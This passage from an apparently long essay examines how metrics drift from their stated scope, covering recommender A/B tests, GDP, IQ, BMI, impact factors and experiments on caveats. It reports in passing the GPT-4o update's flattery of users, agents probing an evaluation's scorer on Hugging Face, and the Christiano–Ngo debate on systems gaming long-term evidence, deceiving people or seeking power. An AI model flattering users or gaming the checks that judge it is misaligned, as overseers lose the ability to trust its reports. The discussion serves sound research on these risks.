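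| Old ranking | 71% | 67% | −4 points |

Sleep got worse in both groups, so something besides the new ranking probably accounts for about four of the six points. The best estimate of the ranking's effect is the difference between the two changes, a fall of two points. Stray and colleagues analysed their surveys this way.

Companies can run tests with large comparison groups. Bing (2013) describes giving a new version to about 10% of users after a smaller first test, and comparing them with another 10% who kept the existing one. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes a study in which Twitter's own team and outside academics put about 2 million users on a newest-first feed. Compared with that feed, the algorithm favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones. Researchers can return to a comparison group later to look for effects that nobody thought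 of at the start.

The size of the group limits how small an effect the company can detect. In the video app's experiment, about 5,000 survey answers for each version gave a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. To reduce this margin to half a point, the company would need about 71,000 answers for each version. With a response rate of 12%, it would have to ask about 590,000 people for each. A difference of half a point may still be important, since it amounts to 50,000 people out of ten million viewers.

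Running the experiment for longer may not make its results more certain. Kohavi and colleagues found that the uncertainty in several of Bing's key metrics did not shrink over time. Experiments still need to be long because some harm appears late. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm, so their six-month study was probably long enough for the outcomes they measured. But a child's reading or an adult's friendships could take years to change, and by then most companies will have moved everyone to the new version.

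Comparing groups also misses harm that reaches both of them. If a recommender rewards angry videos, creators will make more of them, and people on the old ranking will see some of these too. The experiment then measures only the extra harm to people on the new ranking. Stray and colleagues make the same point about benefits: they expect their rankings would do more good if a whole platform adopted them, because writers and politicians would have a reason to post more constructively. A company can look for such effects by releasing a new version in some countries before others, but it will have few countries to compare, and they differ in many other ways.

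Milli and colleagues point out that people often follow accounts because an algorithm once showed them those accounts. Even a newest-first feed therefore reflects the algorithm's past recommendations, so comparing the algorithmic feed with it may understate the algorithm's total effect.

### Deciding in advance what stops the system

OpenAI's testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update, but the company gave more weight to good A/B test results. A stopping rule states in advance which result will count against a release, who can act on it and which version the company will go back to. OpenAI did have an earlier version to go back to, and Constellation Research says restoring it took about 24 hours.

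Deciding how much evidence of harm to require is difficult. A company that watches 20 unrelated guardrail measures, with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if the new version does no harm. Managers who see many false alarms will start to ignore alarms. Kohavi and colleagues recommend constantly running A/A tests, which give two groups the same version. If a measure raises an alarm in much more than 5% of these tests, something is wrong with the experiment itself.

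The video app's stopping rule requires a bad result two weeks in a row. Suppose chance alone would produce a bad result in one week out of 40. If the weeks were independent, two in a row would happen by chance about once in 1,600 pairs of weeks. But many of the same people are in both weeks, so the results are related and false alarms would be more common. Waiting for the second week also allows another week of harm when the problem is real. That might be reasonable for tiredness but not for advice that leads people to hurt themselves.

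Early trends can also mislead. Kohavi and colleagues describe a new feature that seemed to do badly at first but improved steadily over four days, so its owners could expect a positive result by the sixth day. They warn that such trends often appear even when users' reaction to the feature is not changing. Setting the length of the test in advance makes it harder for a team to keep a harmful version running because its results seem to be improving.

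The rule should also specify whether stopping a release requires evidence of harm, or continuing it requires evidence that any harm is small. Suppose the survey result for a new version is half a point lower than for the old one, with a margin of error of 2 points. If the company must stop only when there is clear evidence of harm, the release goes ahead. If it must first rule out a fall of more than 2 points, the release stops, because the true fall could be as large as 2.5 points. The second approach requires larger experiments and makes more sense where the harm would be serious or hard to undo.

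### Whether easily measured goals will pull ahead

All these checks rely on people noticing that a proxy has failed and correcting it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2019 that this could work for a while and then stop. He first observes that trial and error suits some goals much better than others. For example, someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones succeed, but there is no quick result to learn from when the goal is to help Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants.

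Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap, because it can search through a huge number of strategies for reaching any measurable goal. He expects people to build proxies for the things they care about and, at first, to repair them as they fail. But as the systems become more complex, repairing them would also require trial and error, guided by another measurable goal. Human reasoning about what kind of future we want would gradually lose influence. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, since people would be getting richer for part of this time.

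Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, is sceptical. He points out that useful technologies usually do more good than harm. Google Search mainly optimises easily measured goals, yet it has given people much better access to information. He also doubts that competition will force institutions to hand control to systems that optimise such goals, since governments do not pursue even GDP with much determination and the largest technology companies have plenty of money to spare. A system that could keep raising a number despite determined human opposition would need a broad understanding of the world, so Ngo thinks it could also learn to follow vague instructions. If it understood the instructions but deceived people instead of following them, it would be a misaligned agent, which is a separate and more familiar worry.

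Training requires feedback that is cheap enough to collect in huge quantities. After a system is released, people can judge it with evidence that takes more time and money to gather, such as a survey a year later. Ngo argues that a system will not learn to game evidence that played no part in its training. He also expects thousands of researchers to study the effects of the most powerful systems.

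Christiano replies that developers will look for training methods that also do well on the later evidence, so they will select for that too. A system could then learn to produce results that still look good after a year, whether or not they are good. Ngo answers that this selection is weak because a year-long test allows very few attempts. Christiano thinks developers could speed up the selection by training on perhaps 10,000 past examples of year-long plans.

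Another critic asked why people could not keep fixing the systems, as YouTube did when it stopped ranking videos by clicks. Christiano largely accepts this point. He now thinks such a failure would become permanent mainly through AI systems that seek power for themselves. He also thinks people will most likely solve enough of the problem to avoid a catastrophe.

Recent events give each of them some support. OpenAI reversed the GPT-4o update within days, as Ngo would expect, but users could see the flattery in their own conversations. They would have found a slow change in their own beliefs much harder to notice. Ngo's argument that systems won't game a test they were not trained on looks weaker since the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how an evaluation's scorer worked.

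A developer can guard against the selection Christiano describes by setting aside one measure that is not used to choose between versions. An independent team could interview a few hundred users each year and withhold the results from anyone who makes that choice. If the interview results get worse while every guardrail metric stays within its limit, the guardrails no longer cover what matters. Once the developer starts using the interview results to choose versions, they will need to set aside a new measure.

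## How earlier measures came to stand for welfare

In 1934 the economist Simon Kuznets gave the US Senate the first official estimates of American national income. He stated their scope by defining national income, listing what the estimates left out and telling readers not to infer welfare from them. Gross domestic product (GDP), the successor to Kuznets's measure, is now the best-known example of a number that people read as a measure of welfare despite such warnings.

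GDP is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period. Statisticians count only final goods and services to avoid counting anything twice, so they include butter but not the cream that went into it.

### What Kuznets told the Senate

In 1932, three years into the Great Depression, nobody in Washington knew how far the economy had shrunk. Senator Robert La Follette believed that more federal spending would help, but the government lacked the information it needed to decide where to spend, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020). His resolution directed the Department of Commerce to produce estimates of national income, and the department borrowed Simon Kuznets from a private research institute.

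A shorter summary, *National Income, 1929-1932* (Kuznets, 1934), defines national income as the market value of all goods and direct services produced in a year, minus the value of the materials and equipment used up in producing them. The total fell 53%, from $83.0 billion in 1929 to $39.4 billion in 1932. Prices had also fallen, and Kuznets thought the drop at constant prices was between 30% and 40%.

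He left several things out:

- Unpaid work in the family, such as cooking and child care. He regarded it as part of family life and not of the nation's business life.
- The benefit of living in a home one owns, worth about $2.7 billion in 1930. He doubted that owning a home counted as taking part in the economy.
- The benefit of owning other durable goods, which he left out for similar reasons.
- Illegal trade, such as bootlegging.

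In *Measures and Motivations*, Kane (2012) adds that Kuznets thought some of these items belonged in national income in principle, but that a lack of good data kept them out.

Kuznets also wrote the text of the full report, the Department of Commerce's *National Income, 1929-32* (1934). In its first chapter he concluded that the welfare of a nation can "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income as defined above", because the total does not show how income is distributed or how hard and unpleasant it was to earn. *Measuring the economy* later quoted the sentence without "as defined above", and The Guardian's *The man who invented GDP* omitted the same words and changed "measurement" to "measure". The omitted words limit the warning to one definition of national income, and Kuznets did not say that every possible definition would have the same fault.

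He predicted how people would misuse the number. In passages that Policy Research in Macroeconomics' *GDP* reproduces, he complained that users read their own ideas of welfare into income estimates, whatever the estimator had assumed. One of his examples was concluding from a 30% fall in national income, at constant prices, that welfare had fallen by 30%. The figures the Senate had just received could easily lead readers to make this mistake. Another example was claiming that a country with twice its neighbour's income is twice as well off.

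### Welfare was part of the idea from the start

The usual story about Kuznets is wrong about both what he wanted and the economists who came before him. In that story, he built a modest technical measure, and careless people later took it for welfare.

The Cambridge economist A. C. Pigou had connected national income with welfare more than twenty years earlier. According to *Good, Economic Welfare and the National Dividend*, Pigou's *Wealth and Welfare* (1912) treated economic welfare as one component of the general good, and examined how it depends on the size, distribution and variability of the "national dividend", his term for national income. In *The Economics of Welfare* (Pigou, 1920), he called the dividend the "objective counterpart of economic welfare". By economic welfare he meant only the part of welfare that people can relate to money, but he argued that whatever raises it probably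 raises total welfare too, unless there is specific evidence to the contrary.

Pigou knew that the national dividend counted some work inconsistently. He observed that it falls if a man marries his housekeeper, although she may do the same work as before. His readers still had a respectable reason to treat rising national income as a sign of rising welfare, provided they looked for evidence against it in each case. People who skip that check are inferring welfare from income alone, which Kuznets warned against.

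Kuznets himself wanted a measure closer to welfare. According to the obituary *Simon Kuznets 1901–1985*, he viewed national income estimates as indicators of changes in economic welfare. In a published comment on Morris Copeland's *Concepts of National Income* (1937), he described a measure that would subtract spending on armaments, most advertising and much of finance and speculation, which he thought did people a "dis-service". It would also subtract the cost of subways and expensive city housing, because people pay for these mainly to earn a living.

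By 1946 Kuznets was more cautious about who should decide what to subtract. In *Problems of Interpretation*, Kuznets (1946) says it would be instructive to count only goods that meet scientific and ethical standards, which many foods and medicines would fail. But an estimator who did this would be setting himself up as a social philosopher. For the ordinary estimates, Kuznets accepted whatever people were willing to buy, as long as it was legal.

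He thought that what national income left out was a bigger problem than what it wrongly included. A rough estimate put housewives' work in 1929 at $23 billion, more than a quarter of national income. Leaving out this work distorts measured growth as well as the total, because families gradually buy more of what they used to make.

**Example – bread from the baker**

Suppose a country's market output is worth 80 and its unpaid household work is worth 20. Twenty years later, market output is 100, but household work has fallen to 10 because families now buy the bread and clothes they used to make. National income, which here counts only market output, has grown by 25%. Output from both sources combined has grown by only 10%, from 100 to 110.

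### Why wartime planners wanted a different number

The Second World War settled the matter against Kuznets. *The Impolitic Wisdom of Simon Kuznets* quotes an explanation by the economist Diane Coyle, from her history of GDP. Under the older definitions, the economy would appear to shrink if people had fewer goods to consume, even while factories produced more weapons. In 1941, she writes, the federal agency for prices and civilian supply recommended more government spending for the next year, and the recommendation failed on this ground. (Coyle links the "dis-service" passage to the presentation of his first accounts to Congress in 1937, but those accounts had reached the Senate in 1934.)

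The following figures are invented, and they ignore wear on equipment. All the weapons are used up within the year.

| | Peace | War |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer goods | 90 | 70 |
| New civilian equipment and buildings | 10 | 0 |
| Weapons | 0 | 50 |
| Total if only additions to the stock of weapons count | 100 | 70 |
| Total if all weapons count | 100 | 120 |

The figure of 70 better shows how much people have to live on, but a planner who wants to know how much the country can produce needs the figure of 120.

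In 1942 the Department of Commerce began publishing gross national product (GNP), which counts all government purchases of goods and services. Kane describes the dispute that followed between Kuznets and Milton Gilbert, who was in charge of the new estimates. Kuznets objected that if all government spending counts as final product, more spending will always raise measured output, whether or not it benefits anyone. Gilbert answered that his method meant accountants did not have to judge which spending was beneficial or necessary. Tracking welfare requires someone to decide what is good for people, so a total that avoids such decisions has a weaker claim to track it.

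The accounts were very useful for wartime planning. Fogel recounts in *Simon S. Kuznets* that Robert Nathan, a former student of Kuznets, used them before Pearl Harbor to show that the country could produce far more weapons than the military believed. After Pearl Harbor, the military asked for more than the economy could deliver in the time available. Kuznets, who by then was working with Nathan on the War Production Board, found that the military's plan risked severe shortages of parts, and the government based its targets on his analysis.

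Kuznets still objected in 1946. He wrote that "total expenditures" might be a better name for the Commerce Department's figure, since it added up spending by individuals, businesses and governments, but the department kept the name GNP.

### From a planning tool to a target

After the war, economists used the totals to compare countries. Kuznets led much of this work and studied long-run growth in Japan and 14 nations of Europe and America. He had already warned that such comparisons can mislead when two societies want different things from their economies, because the standard used may suit only one of them. In 1953 the United Nations published its first System of National Accounts, a set of international rules for compiling the figures.

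Governments then began to set targets for economic growth. Japan adopted a plan in 1960 to double its national income within ten years. In 1961 the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, set a joint target of 50% growth in GNP by 1970. Today national income also helps determine how much each country pays to the United Nations, and European Union rules limit government deficits to 3% of GDP. In China, where growth figures have mattered for officials' careers, the governor of Liaoning province admitted in 2017 that local officials had faked fiscal data for several years.

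The 2008 edition of the System of National Accounts, which sets out the rules for calculating GDP, acknowledges that people often take GDP as a measure of welfare but does not claim that it is one. It gives the example of a severe winter combined with a flu epidemic. People buy more fuel, warm clothing and medical care, so production may well rise, but most would say they had a worse year. The people who most need this warning are unlikely to read it, because it is in a manual of hundreds of pages.

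The lack of an alternative also contributed. Jorgenson (2017) argues in *Production and Welfare* that GDP's originators intended it as a measure of production, and that people widely misused it as a measure of welfare because the national accounts contained no such measure. A minister reporting on how citizens were doing therefore had no official total to cite except GDP.

### Binet's test

In 1904 the psychologist Alfred Binet joined a new French government commission on schooling for children who could not keep up in ordinary classes. The next year he and the physician Théodore Simon published a scale of 30 short tasks, arranged from easy to hard, to help identify pupils who needed special teaching. Binet wrote that the scale did not, strictly speaking, measure intelligence, because intellectual qualities can't be laid end to end like lengths. He later objected to people who treated a child's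 intelligence as a fixed quantity that teaching could not increase.

A revision in 1908 assigned each task to an age, so each child's results gave a mental age. In 1912 the German psychologist William Stern proposed dividing the mental age by the child's real age. Being two years behind is much more serious at 4 than at 14, and the ratio reflects this. Multiplied by 100, it is 50 for a 4-year-old with a mental age of 2, and 86 for a 14-year-old with a mental age of 12. Stern's ratio became the intelligence quotient, or IQ.

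American psychologists adopted the test without keeping to its stated limits. Henry Goddard, who translated it, and Lewis Terman, who published the Stanford–Binet version in 1916, believed it measured something largely inherited. During the First World War, psychologists gave related tests to about 1.7 million army recruits. Officials also used mental ages to decide who was "feeble-minded". Virginia's case for sterilising Carrie Buck, who was 18, included a Stanford–Binet result that gave her a mental age of nine. The Supreme Court allowed the operation in 1927, and American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under laws like Virginia's.

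States had passed sterilisation laws before Terman's version of the test appeared, and supporters of those laws would have found other evidence without it. But the score made a contested judgement look like a measurement.

### Body mass index

Body mass index (BMI) is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. In the 1830s the Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet, who was trying to describe the average person rather than diagnose anyone, noticed that adults' weight rises roughly with the square of their height. In 1972 the physiologist Ancel Keys and his colleagues compared several indices of weight for height, using data on more than 7,400 men, and no women, from five countries. They gave BMI its modern name and judged it at least as good as the other indices for indicating relative fatness, though not fully satisfactory.

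The index was cheap to measure because any clinic has scales and a way to measure height. Health agencies set thresholds at 25 for "overweight" and 30 for "obese". In 1998 the US National Institutes of Health lowered its threshold for overweight from about 27 or 28 to 25, which reclassified more than 25 million Americans as overweight. Doctors and insurers came to use the thresholds to decide who could have surgery or weight-loss drugs.

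**Example – two men with a BMI of 27.8**

A rower and an office worker are both 1.80 metres tall and weigh 90 kilograms, so both have a BMI of 27.8 (90 ÷ 1.80²) and fall in the same category. The rower's extra weight is muscle, while the office worker's is fat around the waist, which carries more risk.

BMI still works fairly well for large groups, because few people are as muscular as rowers. In a 2023 policy, the American Medical Association accepted that BMI tracks body fat in the general population but considered it less reliable for individuals, and advised doctors to use it together with other measures. This again limits BMI to roughly the use Keys had tested about fifty years earlier.

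### The journal impact factor

Eugene Garfield, who founded the Science Citation Index, developed the journal impact factor with Irving Sher in the early 1960s. They needed a way to choose which journals to include in the index. A simple count of citations would have favoured large journals, so they used an average:

impact factor for 2025 = citations in 2025 to what the journal published in 2023 and 2024 ÷ number of research articles and reviews it published in those two years

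A journal's impact factor is an average across its articles and a poor guide to any one of them. Suppose a journal published 100 articles, of which one received 401 citations and the other 99 received one each. Its impact factor would be 5, but an article picked at random would almost certainly have received one citation.

Committees nevertheless used the number to judge papers and the people who wrote them. A 2019 study by Erin McKiernan and colleagues found that 40% of the research-intensive North American universities in its sample mentioned impact factors in their promotion and tenure documents, mostly with approval. Some universities also based cash rewards for researchers on the impact factor. In China, the average reward for a paper in *Nature* or *Science* reached almost $44,000 by 2016. Some journals tried to raise their impact factors. In a 2012 survey by Allen Wilhite and Eric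 Fong, about one researcher in five said that an editor had pressed them to add citations to the editor's own journal.

Garfield, who invented the impact factor, objected to its use in judging individuals and compared it to nuclear energy, a mixed blessing that could do harm in the wrong hands. In 2012 a group of editors and publishers drafted the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, which asks institutions not to use journal averages such as the impact factor in place of judging the research itself. In 2020 China's government told universities to stop paying researchers for publishing papers.

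### How the drift happens

Four things recur in these histories: people repeat the number without its caveat, no other number is as easy to get, money or rank comes to depend on it, and its name, or the name of one of its categories, suggests that it measures welfare.

| | GDP | Binet's test | BMI | Impact factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caveat left behind | Kuznets's warning about welfare | Binet's denial that the scale measures intelligence | Keys tested it on groups of men | Garfield built it to choose journals |
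| Harder alternative | Deciding what is good for people | Watching a child learn over months | Measuring body fat | Reading the paper |
| What came to depend on it | National targets, deficit limits | Schooling, sterilisation | Surgery, drugs, insurance | Jobs, cash rewards |
| Suggestive name | "Growth", "national income" | "Intelligence quotient" | "Normal weight" | "Impact" |

A caveat is easily lost because it takes a paragraph to state, while the number fits in a headline or on a form. This seems to happen even when the author is alive to repeat the caveat. Binet died in 1911, before most of the misuse of his intelligence test, but Kuznets lived until 1985 and argued for decades that national income should not be read as a measure of welfare.

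A second measure can be useful even if it is no better than the first, because readers may ask why when the two give conflicting results. Doctors could compare body mass index with waist measurements, but they recorded waist measurements less often. GDP had no official alternative, and a 2026 United Nations proposal to publish other measures beside it is meant to change that.

Once money or rank depends on a number, the people affected have a reason to defend it, or at least to stop questioning it in public. By Goodhart's law, the number may also become less accurate as it becomes more important.

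The name is the weakest explanation for why people came to read a measure as welfare. "Gross domestic product" is a dull and accurate name, but people still came to treat it as a measure of welfare. Another case from the same period suggests that a better name achieves little by itself. During the Second World War, American unions complained that the official cost of living index understated how much harder it had become to get by. In 1945 the Bureau of Labor Statistics renamed it a consumers' price index, which described it more exactly. Even so, pensioners in the United States now receive "cost-of-living adjustments" calculated from it.

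### Remembering only the failures

These four cases are famous because they went wrong. Few people write the history of a metric that people understood correctly and used as intended, so a list of famous cases makes drift look more common than it is. It can also make the four conditions look like causes, even though they may be just as common where no drift occurs.

The consumer price index is a partial counterexample. Enormous sums depend on it, and it has no rival of equal standing, yet few people would say that low inflation alone made a year good for everyone. The Apgar score is another. In the early 1950s the anaesthetist Virginia Apgar proposed rating newborn babies from 0 to 10 on five signs, such as heart rate and breathing, so that staff would quickly notice which ones needed help. Hospitals all over the world still use it for this, although some doctors and lawyers began to treat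 a low score as a prediction of later disability, and medical bodies had to warn them against it. No hospital's income or baby's school place depends on the score, which fits the account, but one case can't establish much.

A fair test of the four conditions would start with a list of metrics chosen without regard to how they were later used, such as every index that one statistical office launched in a given decade. Researchers would record which conditions each metric met and how newspapers and officials had described it. Until someone does this, the conditions are best treated as reasons to watch a metric more closely, not as a way to estimate how likely it is to be read as a measure of overall welfare.

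The histories may also exaggerate how completely these measures came to stand for welfare. Kuznets pointed out in 1946 that countries had repeatedly accepted a smaller national product for the sake of other goals, such as shorter working hours. Governments that promote growth still ban some profitable activities. GDP also gives some indication of welfare. When the economists Charles Jones and Peter Klenow combined consumption, leisure, life expectancy and inequality into a single measure in 2016, they found that it correlated highly with GDP per person across countries, though the gap for a particular country was often large. Someone who guesses that people live better in a country with ten times the income will usually be right. It is much less safe to infer that people's lives have improved when one country's GDP rises 2% in a year, which is the kind of figure most people see.

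### Value capture

Drift is a mistake in reasoning, but the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a different process, which he calls value capture. A person starts with values that are rich and subtle, or still forming. She then enters a setting where she encounters a simplified version of them, usually a number, which comes to dominate her practical reasoning.

His examples include people who take up exercise for their health and end up pursuing step counts, and academics who begin by caring about understanding and end up caring about citations. He also draws on the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder's research on American law school rankings. Schools differed in what they valued, so applicants used to have to work out what they wanted from a legal education. Once there was a single ranking, many just tried to get into the highest-ranked school that would take them.

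Value capture differs from gaming in that the person comes to want the number itself. The rat catchers of Hanoi, who were gaming the measure, wanted the bounty and never cared about the tails. The pupils who opened the study app to protect their streaks may be a small case of value capture, if the streak had replaced learning as their goal.

Nguyen offers several reasons why this is attractive. A number makes it clear whether you are doing well, which your own values rarely do. It also makes achievements easy to compare and to explain to strangers, because institutions strip out the context that only insiders would understand. A dean can then compare a chemist with a historian. But he argues that the person gives up adjusting her values to her own life. An institution chose the number for its own purposes, and many other people have to be able to use it, so it is unlikely to fit her well.

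One objection is that people often benefit from simple goals. A new runner who aims for three runs a week may enjoy running more than if she asked herself every morning what exercise was for. Nguyen accepts that such goals can motivate people. The danger is being unable to drop them when they stop helping. It is also hard to tell capture from ordinary incentives. A young researcher who chases high-impact journals may privately despise them and simply need a job. One could check whether she still chases them after she has tenure, when impact factors matter less to her career. Nguyen's argument rests mostly on examples, so it doesn't establish how many people would.

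If he is right about even some of them, better wording won't make a scope statement sufficient, because the statement corrects what readers believe about a metric and a captured person may believe nothing false. A professor can sign the San Francisco declaration, explain accurately why readers can learn little about a paper from an impact factor, and still choose journals by it. Experiments on caveats that test only what readers conclude from a number would not detect its continued influence on their choices.

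## Whether readers keep to a stated scope

Nobody can tell from history how much Kuznets's warning achieved, because there is no version of the 1930s without it for comparison. Experiments can make such a comparison by giving some people a result with its limits and others the same result without them. The most useful ones are on health news, prescription drugs and managers' performance measures.

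### The argument in five premises

The argument that a scope statement prevents drift depends on five premises:

1. The developer knows the metric's scope.
2. People who repeat the number also repeat the statement.
3. Readers notice the statement and understand it.
4. Readers keep to it even when they would gain by ignoring it.
5. The system stays within the range where the statement was true.

If each of the five premises holds 80% of the time, given that the earlier ones hold, all five will hold only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). The 80% is invented, but the example shows that a scope statement could fail more often than it works even if no single premise is a serious weakness. The statement may still be worth writing, since it does some good even if it reaches only a fifth of readers.

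### Whether the developer knows the scope

Few developers write down the limits of their models. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined 74,970 models on Hugging Face as of October 2022. Fewer than half (32,111) had a model card. The researchers used keywords to identify the cards' sections.

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
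| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |

Only about 7% of all models, with or without a card, had a limitations section. But models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads, so the 7% figure understates how well informed the typical user was.

We can't tell from these counts whether developers knew the limits and left them out or had never found them. Some evidence supports the second explanation. In Hugging Face's study of its own users, the sections on limitations and uses were the hardest to write. A developer can describe training from her own records, but describing the limits requires tests she may not have run.

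A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, taking about 40 minutes for each. Weekly downloads of these models then rose moderately compared with similar models, so developers have little reason to fear that a fuller card will deter users. But 40 minutes is only enough to record what someone already knows. The developers of the invented video app needed an eight-week experiment to learn that a weight of 3 on minutes was too high.

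Many of the limitations sections were also little help in judging scope. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89.2% of these sections included a disclaimer, such as "not intended for production". Such a disclaimer discourages use but doesn't show where anyone has tested the model. Across all cards, only 8.1% of the sections on uses discussed misuse or out-of-scope use. The data are four years old and include many hobby projects, so they are a poor guide to what large companies publish now.

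A developer can know which people, setting and range she tested, but she cannot know everything the metric omits. She can therefore rule out every inference she has not tested, not only those she knows to be false.

### Whether people repeat the statement with the number

Most people learn of a result second-hand. *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) tested whether caveats in press releases carry over into news stories. Nine British press offices supplied 312 press releases about health research, most of it observational. An observational study might find that wine drinkers get more cancer, for example, without establishing that wine is the cause.

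The researchers randomly assigned each press release to one of four groups:

- Wording: they suggested matching the headline and main claim to the evidence, so that wine "may increase" the risk of cancer.
- Statement: they suggested adding a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect.
- Both of these changes.
- Control: they suggested replacing an unimportant word with a synonym.

The press offices could refuse any suggestion. The researchers then analysed 2,257 news stories based on the releases. The first two columns of figures compare the randomly assigned groups, and the last two compare releases by their final content.

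| Share of news stories with | Change suggested | Not suggested | Release had it | Release did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A headline that matched the evidence | 56% | 52% | 60% | 32% |
| A main claim that matched the evidence | 62% | 60% | 67% | 39% |
| A statement about cause and effect | 15% | 10% | 20% | under 1% |

In the randomized comparison, only the difference in headlines was statistically significant. The result for the statements was compatible with both no effect and more than double the odds. The comparison was weak because the groups had become too similar. Press offices rejected the added sentence in 45 of the 159 releases where the researchers intended one, and many releases in the other groups already had one.

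The comparison by content gives a much clearer result, but it is no longer random, and an office that adds caveats may also brief journalists more carefully. Still, most journalists who reported the caveat probably found it in the press release. Even on these more favourable figures, four out of five stories dropped the caveat.

Readers retained limits more often when the headline stated them. This suggests that the video app's company should put the scope in the claim itself. "64% of the users who answered our survey judged their time well spent" is harder to separate from its limits than "our users are happier" with a footnote.

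Companies may worry that caution makes a result less newsworthy. In the trial, 53% of releases with a suggested statement received coverage, against 56% of the others, a difference that was not significant. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016), an observational study that preceded the trial, cites an earlier finding that exaggerated university press releases did not get more coverage.

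Language models now write many of the summaries that people read. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They classed a conclusion as broad if it did at least one of three things:

- described a whole category of people or things without a quantity such as "many" or "75%"
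- reported a result in the present tense, as though it held beyond the people in the study
- recommended an action.

One abstract concluded that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B summarised this as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary left out the dose, the period and the comparison, and its claim of safety went beyond the abstract's conclusion.

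The next table gives the share of summaries with a broad conclusion for 100 medical abstracts. Of the abstracts themselves, 20% had one.

| Model | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made three of these models more likely to draw broad conclusions. Across the experiment, it roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with a simple request. Setting the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0 instead of 0.7 cut the odds by 76%. Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals, although tests with 100 abstracts could easily miss a modest difference.

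Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries that experts had written for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries. The share of summaries with a broad conclusion differed by a smaller factor. For example, if 40% of the experts' summaries had contained one, the share for the models would have been 76%.

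The test counts a conclusion as broad even if the only change is from "was associated" to "is associated", so seriously misleading summaries are less common than these figures suggest. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and current ones may have different rates. Even so, a developer can't rely on an automatic summary to include the limits of her results, even if she asks for accuracy.

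Readers usually don't keep to a stated scope when the caveat is separate from the result, but they do so more often when the limit is part of the claim.

### Whether readers notice and understand the statement

People can use a simple caveat if they see it when they make a choice. Medical Xpress' *U.S. public may not be aware of important uncertainties about drug benefits* (2011) describes a trial in which the physicians Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin gave 2,944 American adults information about two cholesterol drugs. One drug had only been shown to lower cholesterol, while the other had been shown to reduce heart attacks. Lower cholesterol is a surrogate outcome, a proxy that medical researchers measure in place of what patients care about. (Regulators have rules about when to accept one.)

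Henry (2011), in *Even brief explanations help patients make better medication decisions*, reports that 39% of participants initially believed, wrongly, that the US Food and Drug Administration approved only "extremely effective" drugs.

Schwartz and Woloshin randomly divided the participants into three groups. One received no explanation, one read that an improved surrogate outcome does not always mean that patients benefit, and one read the same explanation plus advice on which kind of drug to ask for. Without an explanation, 59% chose the drug that reduced heart attacks, compared with 71% with either explanation. The 12-percentage-point difference had a margin of error of about 5 or 6 points.

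Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public* quotes the researchers' conclusion that "nondirective explanations worked as well as directive ones". A scope statement may therefore not need to tell readers what to do, as long as it makes clear what the metric can't establish.

Of those who read an explanation, 29% still chose the drug that had only been shown to lower cholesterol. Their choices were also hypothetical, and the researchers put the explanation in front of them. Outside an experiment, people have to find the caveat among messages that favour the product. In *The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013), the same researchers note that American consumers see $4 billion worth of drug advertising a year, which typically leaves out data on how well the drugs work.

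How a developer words the caveat also matters. Adams and colleagues cite research in which even students who had taken courses in research design struggled to judge which studies support a causal claim, but readers do notice whether a claim is cautious or strong. The video app's statement would therefore be clearer to most people if it put "watching more may not be better for you" before "weights from 0 to 3". Adams and colleagues also mention related research in which caveats made scientists seem less confident but didn't make readers less interested.

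A complete scope statement contains many limits, but *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs* tested only one uncertainty per choice. A newer protocol, *Communicating uncertainties associated with the benefits and risks of new cancer drugs* (2025), outlines two national surveys that will test the effect of describing several. One of five groups will see only a drug's benefits and harms, and the other four will also see brief statements about what is uncertain.

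There is good evidence that many people understand one short caveat placed beside the decision it concerns, but much less reason to expect them to find and absorb a page of limitations.

### Whether readers act on it when they would gain by ignoring it

A reader whose pay depends on a number has a reason to forget its limits. One result is surrogation, the accounting researchers' term for acting as though a measure were the thing it stands for. For example, a manager who is supposed to satisfy customers may come to care only about satisfaction survey scores.

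In two experiments reported in *Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012), managers were most prone to surrogation when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategy, and less so when it depended on several. Later work found that linking pay to a measure isn't necessary for surrogation. According to *Surrogation*, the presence of a measure is enough, and treating the measure as the goal takes less mental effort than keeping the two distinct. A brain-imaging experiment, *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, offers a possible reason. Brain regions that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones also responded more to phrases about measures than to phrases about strategy.

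The most informative experiment for scope statements used chess. SF Magazine's *let me explain!* describes how the accounting researcher Jeremiah Bentley asked experienced players to study chessboards and bet on whether white or black would win. The players also saw each board's material count, which compares the pieces each side has left but ignores where they stand. They did not see a chess program's score, which also accounts for position and is a better guide to who is winning.

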